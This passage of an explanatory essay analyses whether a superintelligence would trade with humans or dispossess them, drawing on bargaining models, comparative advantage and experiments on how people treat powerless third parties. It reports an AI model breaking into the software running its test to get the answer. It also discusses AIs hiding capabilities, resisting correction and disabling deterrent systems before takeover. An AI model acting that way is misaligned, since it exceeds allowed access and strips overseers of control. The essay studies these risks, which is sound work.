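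Filan points out that the strongest AIs could instead seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Conquerors of land can't multiply themselves so directly. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centres. He adds that small, cheap AIs may always be better suited to simple jobs. Weaker AIs would have leverage in both cases, but this helps humans only if those AIs see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves too.

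### How mixed the two populations are

Hanson and Assadi both put much of their hope in a long period in which humans and AIs work, trade and own things together. Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to dispossess humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly. If many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that include people, Assadi expects something more like the relationship between Amazon and an ice cream seller on a beach, who respect each other's property despite a huge difference in sophistication. But a government stronger than Amazon would punish it for robbing the ice cream seller, whereas nobody outside the AIs could punish them for robbing humans.

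How well shared institutions protect humans therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. In January 2026, Assadi estimated a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating rate. That is a personal estimate based on very noisy data, and people who think such an explosion is likely should expect shared institutions to protect humans much less.

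Assadi also wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but theirs relies on trade between humans and AIs. If AIs are denied all rights, they could easily come to side with each other against humans, as slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people.

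Mixing doesn't always protect a minority, though. German Jews lived and worked among other Germans, and the Nazi government had to define in law who counted as Jewish before it could strip them of their rights and property. Many other Germans bought seized businesses cheaply and didn't expect to lose their own. Assadi attributes such campaigns to irrational ideology, which may be less of a danger with AIs. Still, the fear of being next did little to stop the Nazi campaign, and nobody would need a legal definition to tell humans from AIs.

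Kokotajlo has also questioned whether gradual integration would be enough. In one thought experiment, he imagines an island, Atlantis, that first trades with Europeans in 1500, when the Europeans are too weak to conquer it. The islanders hire more and more Europeans, but their religion forbids them to understand European technology, much as humans might be unable to understand what AIs invent. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge.

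People can lose control without losing everything, and Hanson never meant his retirees to be in charge. The islanders might keep their houses and pensions. But the Europeans would now write the laws, and they could legally take a lot from the islanders through taxes and fines.

Some harms might not count as theft under anyone's law. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) gives the example of waste heat from computers, which could make the Earth too hot for much of its biological life if enough AIs were running. The AIs would have to decide whether that violated anyone's rights. If they decided it didn't, humans could die from the heat even though no one had taken their property.

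## Would a superintelligence gain more by trading with humans than by taking what they have?

Humans might be safe even without legal protection if a superintelligence could get more by trading with them than by robbing them. A country can gain from trading with a neighbour that is worse at making everything, and people who expect a superintelligence to prefer trade often cite this result from economics. But the result only compares trade with no trade, and a strong enough agent can also steal.

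### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo published the argument in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it, even if the others are faster. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), gives an example in which two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
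|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but its lead is bigger in buns. If Freedonia makes extra buns and buys some of its hot dogs from Sylvania, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five.

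Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but piloting repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. So it might hire a human to do the repairs in exchange for, say, the formula for a vaccine. This could work however capable the AI became, as long as humans didn't use up whatever the AI was short of. An AI short of chips could give people food and energy in return for their work, but one short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

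Chips take energy and materials to make, so once an AI can build its own chip factories, a shortage of chips may become a shortage of energy and materials, which humans need too.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

In the hot dog example, Sylvania would refuse any deal that made it work more than the 50 hours it would work on its own. The best deal Freedonia could get is 20 hot dogs for its 30 buns, which would save it 4 hours. If Sylvania's fields could save Freedonia 5 hours, and it could take them without effort or loss, Freedonia would gain more by taking them than by trading.

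*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, explains why Ricardo's model doesn't apply when one side can take what the other has. In the model, each country can choose to be left alone, so its disagreement point is self-sufficiency and it rejects any trade that would leave it worse off than that. People whom a conqueror can kill or enslave can't choose to be left alone.

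Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose a repair takes a human an hour, and an AI could do it with 5 cents' worth of computing. The AI will pay at most 5 cents, so a human who works ten hours a day earns at most 50 cents. If a day's food costs $3, the human starves, even though hiring humans for repairs is still efficient. Food may also become more expensive if AIs bid for farmland to put solar panels on.

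Yudkowsky makes this point with horses. Comparative advantage didn't save them from slaughter when cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. But as the reply to Yudkowsky points out, horses never chose to trade with their owners, so they are a poor example of comparative advantage failing. They better illustrate what can happen to workers who depend on an employer for food and can't leave.

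### A two-billionth of the sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the view that a superintelligence would spare humans because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He also wouldn't pay you $77 for a biscuit that he could buy for less elsewhere.

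This shows only that being able to keep humans alive with few resources is not in itself a reason to do so. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could easily keep humans alive if it wanted to. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A superintelligence would also give up this little by sparing humans only if it could already use the whole Sun. If it started on Earth, humans would be living on much of the land and using most of the electricity it needed first, so it would give up the most by sparing them at the beginning.

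### When exchange is enough

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when humans would end up better off than they were before AI. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and the outcome depends on:

- $x$, the share that humans get, which leaves $1-x$ for the AI;
- $\kappa$, the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources;
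- $\theta$, its independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure;
- $\gamma$, the damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could achieve;
- $\alpha$, its care, meaning the weight it puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1.

For calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare at

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

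where $s$ measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and $s$ is 1, so their welfare is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans can reach the same level with a quarter of them. This required share, $x_h$, is $1/s$.

Now take an AI with no care. If it makes a deal, it achieves $\kappa(1-x)$. If it doesn't, it keeps all the resources but loses the help of humans and suffers whatever damage they can do, so it achieves $\kappa(\theta - \gamma)$. It prefers the deal only if

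$$x < 1 - \theta + \gamma.$$

Humans are better off than before only if $x$ is greater than $x_h$. A deal that meets both conditions can exist only if

$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma.$$

The humans' share also has to be large enough to keep them supplying the AI, but this minimum may be well below $x_h$.

The table applies the condition to humans who need a share of 0.25:

| Independence, $\theta$ | Damage humans can do, $\gamma$ | Limit on the share the AI would give | Can humans do better than before AI? |
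|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |

So if humans can do no damage, exchange fails once the AI could keep three quarters of its productivity without them. Capability doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies what the AI gets by the same factor with or without a deal. But Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will be more independent and harder to hurt. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, $\gamma$ is 0.5 for an AI that could produce 10 units and only 0.05 for one that could produce 100.

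Salib and Goldstein suggest raising $\gamma$ with an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. A fully independent AI would then leave humans alone only to avoid losing those resources. It would be better off without humans, so it would have good reason to disable the system before taking over.

Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the humans' share, but only up to $1-\theta$. If human help adds 10% to an AI's output, no AI will give more than 10% of the resources for it, however many compete.

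Very unequal partnerships in nature offer limited reason for hope, because they may last only while the stronger partner needs the weaker one. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years, and their hosts still need what they do. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States likewise fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

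### A good deal can exist without being reached

Even if an AI can produce nothing without humans, it may not have to give them much. Suppose humans would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. An AI with almost all the bargaining power can offer them a share of about 0.095, which is just enough to give them the half they would keep anyway, and they will do no better by refusing.

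In one scenario that Mohseni calculates, the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. A deal that leaves humans better off than before remains possible until the AI is about 67% independent. But the deal the two sides actually reach stops leaving humans better off when the AI is only about 34% independent, mainly because the AI's bargaining power has grown.

Humans also compete with one another. If two or more identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, as B and C did when A needed only one of them. To keep good terms, humans need to control something the AI can't get from anyone else.

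A chokepoint may protect only the people who control it. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply. The elite stays above its old level without any care from the AI until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need a care of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is only half independent. They do worse because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the elite's figures for both, they would need no care at that point.

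Humans could refuse to let AI become independent while they can still stop it. They would not need to refuse if the AI made a binding promise and both sides could gain from its independence, but such promises are hard to secure, as the earlier discussion of Fearon showed. Mohseni adds that if humans stop every AI they know to be highly capable, all highly capable AIs, including well-meaning ones, have a reason to hide what they can do.

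### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, only care can keep them above their old level. To give humans the share they need, the AI has to give up $\kappa x_h$ of its own goal, and humans gain 0.63 in welfare. That is worth it to the AI only if

$$\alpha \times 0.63 > (1-\alpha)\,\kappa x_h.$$

With $x_h$ at 0.25, the required care is:

| Capability, $\kappa$ | Minimum under any bargaining rule | If the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
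|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

These numbers depend on the units used for human welfare and for the AI's goal, so a care level of 0.975 has no meaning by itself. Mohseni's claim is about the trend that the required level of care approaches 1 as capability grows.

The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value of that unit to humans who have just enough. A paperclip maximiser meets this condition if it can make ever more paperclips from each tonne of metal as it becomes more capable, but an AI that wants a fixed number of paperclips doesn't. When Mohseni assumed that the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability, the median care required in the hardest cases fell from 0.984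 to 0.511.

One could object that growth will let the AI support humans with very few of its resources. If resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable, the required care would level off. It would stay at about 0.73 if $s$ and $\kappa$ were always equal and the AI had almost all the bargaining power. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. But the required care also depends heavily on the AI's total resources. If humans needed only the Earth's fraction of the Sun's output, the required care for an AI with a capability of 100 would be less than one ten-millionth. The case for near-perfect alignment is therefore much stronger if $x_h$ is a sizeable fraction of everything the AI could have.

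### Four reasons not to take everything

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is much more optimistic. The paper's AI puts no weight on human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. Thompson gives humans a weaker position in each of four games and finds that they have some protection in all of them. The numbers below are illustrative but follow the paper's rankings of outcomes.

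**Sanctions.** Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying zinc and 8 from stealing it, but has a net loss of 3 if humans punish the theft. If humans would lose 6 by letting the theft go and 4 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will punish it. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc. If humans would instead lose 7 by punishing the AI, the threat isn't credible, and the AI steals the zinc.

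**Rival superintelligences.** Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival that would take less. The AI gets 10 if it steals everything today, but only 2 in each later period, because people leave. If it takes a moderate amount, they stay, and it gets 6 every period. Let $S$ be the gain from stealing everything, $s_a$ the later gain after people have left, $T$ the gain from taking a moderate amount, and $\delta$ the value of next period's gains relative to today's. The AI shows restraint if

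$$\delta(S - s_a) \ge S - T.$$

With these numbers, restraint is worth at least as much as theft only if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. When $\delta$ is 0.9, restraint is worth 60 in total and theft is worth 28. The AI never pays for zinc in this game because it can always take some for free.

Thompson acknowledges that this protection disappears if the rivals collude. Two superintelligences that could make binding promises might agree to return anyone who fled. People who flee also can't take their land with them.

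**A patient monopolist.** If people cannot leave, the AI may still let them keep something, because they won't mine much zinc if they can't keep any of it. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that $T$ now stands for a tax. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler gains from leaving subjects enough to keep them productive. A digital mind has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient. For the same reason, an AI that enslaved people would give them food, education and medical care whenever that raised their output by more than it cost.

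Finally, suppose the AI has only one opportunity to deal with humans and will take their zinc if they have already mined a lot of it. The humans therefore mine only what they need for themselves, and the AI must either ignore them or trade on credit, paying now for zinc that they will mine later. If the AI gets 3 by ignoring them, and the later delivery would be worth 5 on arrival, it pays as long as it values the delayed delivery at 60% or more of that amount. Thompson takes this model from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

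Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

### Is human output worth having?

All of Thompson's games except the one with sanctions also depend on the AI getting more from what humans produce than it could get by using their resources itself. In the monopolist example, the AI collects 6 a period in tax but only 2 a period after it has taken everything. Suppose instead that it could run the mines with its own robots and get 7. Theft is then worth 73 in total when $\delta$ is 0.9, compared with 60 for taxation. At 0.99, the totals are 703 and 600. Patience now works against humans, because a more patient AI cares more about the extra unit it will get in every later period.

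Trade on credit has a similar weakness. Humans can refuse to mine more zinc, but the land they live on already exists, so the AI doesn't need their cooperation to take it. If that land is worth more to the AI than the payoff of 3 it gets by ignoring them, it will take the land.

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its attention than mining zinc, such as designing spacecraft. But it could build much simpler machines to do the mining, and if they used less land and energy than human miners, it would have no reason to keep the humans.

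Thompson and Mohseni mostly disagree about which stage of AI development to worry about, rather than about how an AI would respond to incentives. Thompson's monopolist still depends on humans, and Mohseni's model also predicts that such an AI will pay humans or leave them something. Once an AI is fully independent of humans, there is no taxable output left, and Thompson's argument no longer applies. Even before then, the AI in Thompson's model protects humans only to keep them productive, and they could still end up much worse off than they were before AI.

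### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein also think trade could keep the peace, but they limit most of their argument to AIs of roughly human ability. Without rights for AIs, they model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with the AI's payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides therefore attack. A simple promise by humans not to delete AIs might change this, but it would be fragile. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get from mutual peace. They can do both if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

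If AIs can own property and make enforceable contracts, the two sides can trade, and each trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be caught unprepared, but both now prefer peace.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that holds only if the discounting is slight. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, which is plausible if the two sides trade many times a day.

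A more serious problem is that the attacker's payoff is fixed at 5,000, while the value of trade keeps growing. An AI that no longer needed humans could keep producing after it won. If it could earn 4 units with the captured resources in the time each trade would take, no number of trades would deter it.

Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". But they think this group may be small, and that even some superintelligences might fall outside it. An AI would lose interest in peace only if it had nothing to gain from trade and could win with few losses and almost no risk, before humans could destroy what it wanted. These conditions would be hard to meet for the systems they have in mind. Their argument is much less reassuring about an agent that is far better than humans at strategy and whose robots could do human jobs with fewer resources.

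They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised experiment, for example, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from groups that each still have something to offer, so it supports the argument mainly for the period when human work remains valuable.

### An AI that needs nothing from humans

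According to Mohseni, the writer Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This is right about some harms, since a self-sufficient AI has no reason to enslave people or make them work harder. Thompson agrees that such an AI would have little reason to steal.

Mohseni accepts the argument for an AI that can get all it wants without touching anything humans have. Humans would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, and could carry on as before. But an AI can have no use for human work and still want the land and energy that humans use, so these are separate questions:

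| | The AI wants what humans hold | The AI has no use for what they hold |
|---|---|---|
| It needs human work | It taxes them or trades with them | It pays them to work |
| It doesn't need human work | It takes what they hold, unless it cares or something stops it | It leaves them alone, apart from side effects |

An AI could harm humans without attacking anyone. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. But Mohseni reports that Smith makes an exception if AIs can turn energy into more computing, because AIs might then profit by outbidding humans for the energy needed to grow their food.

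A self-sufficient AI could also harm humans severely through side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay the AI to pollute less, and would have more reason to do so the worse the pollution was. But an AI that needs nothing from humans may not want anything they could offer.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a world in which AIs and humans stop trading with each other. The model has two powerful AIs and two humans, and a dollar spent with either AI always buys more than a dollar spent with either human. The AIs therefore buy nothing from the humans. If the humans kept buying from the AIs, they would eventually run out of money because none of it would come back, so the humans trade only with each other.

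This would be a fairly good outcome, since the humans keep an economy of their own. But the model has no theft, and the humans' land is not in danger. It also fixes what a dollar buys from each seller, so humans can't win customers by cutting prices, which they could do in Ricardo's world.

Whether a superintelligence would want what humans hold depends on its goals. Yudkowsky expects at least some to want all the sunlight they can get, because a developer whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs to solve hard problems makes them tenacious. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, a fault stopped one hacking exercise from starting. The model found a way into the software that managed the test, restarted the exercise and had it print the answer.

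This is good evidence that an AI may go to unexpected lengths to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it will want unlimited resources, because the model was trying to get one short piece of text. Still, a tenacious AI with a limited goal might keep gathering resources to make sure it succeeds, and even a lazy one might build a successor that wasn't lazy. If there were many superintelligences, a single one that wanted everything could endanger humans unless the others stopped it.

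Even an easily satisfied AI might not let humans correct it. Barnett's argument works best for people who value only what they can consume. Mohseni also considers people who value the ability to correct the AI so much that no amount of consumption would make up for losing it. Suppose that ability has half the weight in their welfare, and full control would give them a 50% chance of overriding the AI's goal. An AI that fully achieved its goal and had almost all the bargaining power would then accept correction only if its care for humans were at least 0.5. This threshold rises with the chance of overriding the goal, because the AI loses more by accepting correction.

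## Why do people spare the powerless, and would AI systems?

An AI that needed nothing from humans and had nothing to fear from them might still leave them alone, as people often do with those who can't resist. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing without our consent: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

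Hume saw justice as a set of rules, mostly about property, that people follow because everyone gains when others follow them too. We would gain nothing by following these rules with creatures too weak to resist us, since we could take whatever we wanted from them. Humanity, in the sense of compassion, is a separate motive, and Hume's own examples suggest that it often fails. He wrote that Europeans were so much stronger than Native Americans that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. If so, women were safe because they could split a coalition, which is a kind of leverage.

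### Who counts if justice is mutual advantage?

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier bases morality on mutual advantage. He argues that it is rational to be someone who keeps agreements, because others can partly tell what sort of person you are and will deal only with people they trust. This argument gives you no reason to restrain yourself towards someone who has nothing to offer. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities therefore "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

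Many philosophers think this refutes the theory. Brian Barry objected in 1978 that justice seems to matter most when power is very unequal, which is when Hume's account stops applying. In 1990 Allen Buchanan argued that basic rights should depend on what someone is, such as a being with needs of its own, and not on what they can contribute. He added that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how their society organises its work. Someone who can't read, for example, may do well in a farming village but be unemployable in a city where most jobs are in offices. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that social contract theories confuse the people who choose the principles of justice with the people those principles are for. Those who can negotiate could choose principles that also protect those who can't.

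These objections concern what justice requires, so they don't show that self-interested agents will protect anyone. A superintelligence could agree with Nussbaum about justice and still not care about being just. Buchanan's point about work is more useful in practice, because humans could try to build an economy that continues to depend on them. But they would have to do this while they were still in charge, and AIs that wanted more resources would have a reason to redesign that economy later.

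Peter Vanderschraaf tried in 2011 to answer the critics without giving up mutual advantage. Vanderschraaf argued that people who gain from cooperation can make helping the vulnerable a condition of cooperating with each other, so they needn't reserve the benefits for contributors. Say A and B each gain 10 a year by working together, and each gives 1 a year to support C, who can do nothing in return. If either stops giving, the other stops working with it. An agent that keeps giving has 9 every year, while one that stops has 10 once and nothing afterwards. Giving is therefore better unless the agent values next year's gains at less than a tenth of this year's.

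This shows that purely self-interested agents could protect C, but not that they would. A and B would each have 10 a year if they agreed to drop the payments. Two superintelligences could change this custom, like the laws discussed earlier, much more easily than a society of millions could, where anyone who proposed abandoning the vulnerable might damage their reputation. Vanderschraaf concludes that mutual advantage may include too many beings, since the same kind of custom could protect embryos and some animals. One could equally conclude that mutual advantage alone doesn't settle who gets protection.

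Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI should approximate the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. The AI could simulate the negotiation or, when that would take too many resources, follow a simple rule. One of their measures of a good agreement is Nash's product of gains, calculated over everyone affected. This measure includes powerless parties by design, because an agreement scores zero if anyone affected gains nothing.

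The choice of baseline still matters. In the original land example, the disagreement payoffs of A, B and C are 20, 10 and 0. If they shared the remaining 70 units equally, C would get about 23, which is less than the 30 it lived on. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which might justify giving C a higher baseline. Their proposal could protect humans from an AI that wanted to follow it, but it gives other AIs no reason to follow it.

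### A player with no move

Economists have measured how people treat someone powerless, often with variations on the ultimatum game. In the basic version, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who only wanted money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 20% of the total.

Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a powerless third player, Z, to the ultimatum game. Player X proposed how to divide 120 points among X, Y and Z, and nobody got anything unless Y accepted. The 216 participants were students at Tilburg University. Experienced proposers gave Y about 40 points and Z about 10 when Y could see the whole proposal, but Z's share fell almost to the minimum of 5 when Y could see only Y's own share.

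In a third version, Y could see only what Z would get. Proposers then gave Z more than in the second version, and gave Y even less than Z. They seem to have used Z's share to look generous while taking most of the money from Y. Responders didn't protect Z either. They rejected only 39 of 540 proposals, and experienced responders never rejected one purely because Z had been treated badly.

In *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, Kagel and Wolfe (2000) tested whether people deciding on an offer care how rejecting it would affect a bystander. One player proposed how to divide $15 among three people, and one of the other two, chosen at random, accepted or rejected the split. After a rejection, those two players got nothing, but the third person, the bystander, received a fixed sum. In a separate session, the bystander lost $10 instead.

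| Effect of a rejection on the bystander | Offers rejected |
|---|---|
| Gets nothing | 21% |
| Gets $1 | 15% |
| Gets $3 | 18% |
| Gets $12 | 22% |
| Loses $10 | 14% |

The bystander's fate had little effect on whether responders rejected an offer. The rejection rate was lowest when the bystander would lose money, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once Kagel and Wolfe accounted for the size of the offers. The responder's own share mattered much more. In the sessions without losses, responders rejected 80% of offers below $2.50 and only 12% of higher ones. They gave up money to punish a stingy proposer, with almost no regard for a bystander who had done nothing wrong. A person affected by a dispute between two superintelligences might be disregarded in the same way, even if both had a human sense of fairness.

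### Gifts and thefts

People are kinder when they deal with a powerless person directly. In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In 2011, the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined results from more than 100 papers on this game and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, and about 17% split the money equally.

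But A and B in the land example are deciding whether to take C's home, not whether to give C a present. The economist John List found in 2007 that 71% of dictators gave something in an ordinary dictator game, but only about 10% did so when they could also take up to $5 from the other player. Many took money instead. This suggests that dictators often give because the ordinary game offers no other way to act decently. More encouragingly, when both players had earned their money by working, about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took anything, respecting earned property even when nobody could punish them for stealing it.

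Having a little power may be worse for a recipient than having none. In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) used a version of the ultimatum game in which a rejection shrinks both players' shares instead of wiping them out. If the shares shrink by a tenth, for example, a recipient who rejects 20 points out of 100 ends up with 18, and the allocator's 80 falls to 72, so the threat to reject is weak. Allocators offered less as the recipient's power fell, as bargaining theory predicts, but their offers rose again when the recipient had no power.

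Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this to allocators still seeing a weak recipient as an opponent but feeling responsible for a powerless one. Recipients didn't expect this and preferred to have more power.

A purely self-interested allocator would offer a powerless recipient nothing, so this result depends on a feeling that an AI might not have. People don't reliably have that feeling either. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), participants talked face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a greater sense of power felt less distress and less compassion when they heard about the other person's suffering.

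### When two people decide together

People also feel less responsible when they share a decision. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants chose between \$6 for themselves with \$1 for another person, and \$5 for each. About a quarter chose the selfish option. In another version, two participants chose at the same time. If both chose selfishly, they got \$6 each and a third person got \$1. Otherwise, all three got \$5. Either participant could have protected the third person, but about two thirds chose the selfish option, since each could tell themselves that the other might prevent the harm.

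*Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) describes a bargaining experiment with 144 students in Vienna. Two bargainers had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and a third person, who couldn't take part. They could exchange offers but not talk, and if they failed to agree, all three got nothing. The third person received 15.8% of the points on average and got something in 67% of cases.

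Most agreements gave the third person either nothing or exactly a third. When the third person got anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts 94% of the time. Almost no bargainer offered to pay for the third person's share by themselves. Bargainers who wanted to help insisted that their partner make the same sacrifice, and usually gave up if the partner refused.

Schwaninger explains this pattern with a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being better off than others but dislike being worse off at least as much. If both bargainers keep $y$ points and the third person gets $y_C$, bargainer $i$ has utility

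$$u_i = y - \frac{\beta_i}{2}\,(y - y_C),$$

where $\beta_i$ measures how much that bargainer dislikes being better off. Suppose A has a $\beta$ of 0.45, and B's is either 0.7 or 0.9:

| Points for A, B and the third person | A's utility | B's utility at 0.7 | B's utility at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 36, 0 | 27.9 | 23.4 | 19.8 |
| 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

B prefers the equal split in both cases. At 0.7, B barely minds leaving the third person out, and the Nash solution gives that person nothing. At 0.9, B minds enough that the equal split yields the higher product of utilities, so A accepts it. A generous bargainer can therefore protect a third party from a selfish one, but only if it cares enough about the outcome to be hard to bargain with.

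The third person did slightly better in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024). In one treatment, two players could make 100 points together and the third, a null player, added nothing. They had five minutes to agree in a group chat. The third player got 20 points on average instead of the zero that the Shapley value predicts, and an equal split was the most common result. But the roles changed from round to round, so a player who left the third with nothing might be the third player next time. Schwaninger's bargainers kept their roles throughout, so they didn't have to worry about this, and a superintelligence dividing up the Earth wouldn't have to either.

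Even among people, the share a group gets seems to depend a lot on whether it has a formal say in the decision. In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (2015), a proposer divided money with two groups of three people, subject to a committee's approval. A group needed a representative on the committee to get a significant share. The proposals treated the two groups equally only when both had a veto.

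### What holds people back?

Reputation explains part of this restraint. Güth and van Damme's proposers gave Z less when nobody could see Z's share before the decision, so they cared at least partly about how they looked or whether Y would object. But people also give in anonymous experiments, where no one can reward or punish them. They may be following habits from ordinary life, where others usually find out what they did. A superintelligence could probably tell when its conduct would stay secret, and other superintelligences might not mind how it treated humans even if they found out.

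Norms also lead people to spare the powerless. List's dictators behaved as though earned money belonged to the person who had earned it. AIs could learn such a rule from human writing and follow it without having any feelings about humans. However, they would need to keep following it when breaking it became very profitable. People keep many norms partly because others punish those who break them, and a powerless third party can't punish anyone.

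Sympathy is the motive closest to what Mohseni calls care. It often depends on whom people regard as one of their own. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* divided players into artificial groups and had each player share money with two others. Majority players gave less to the minority player than to the other member of their group.

People also treat those they believe to be AIs less generously. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a bargaining game with 2,234 participants, in which any two of three players could agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each player as a human or an AI, but all were human. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less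 per round. If AIs learned to favour their own kind in the same way, they would treat humans less generously.

### Is niceness peculiar to evolved creatures?

Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to have sympathy unless someone works out how to give it to them. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises this view in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't arise in AIs by default in the form we would want. Our ancestors lived in small groups whose members needed each other, and natural selection may have favoured sympathy because it made them good partners. An AI that could calculate when kindness would benefit it wouldn't need to feel sympathy.

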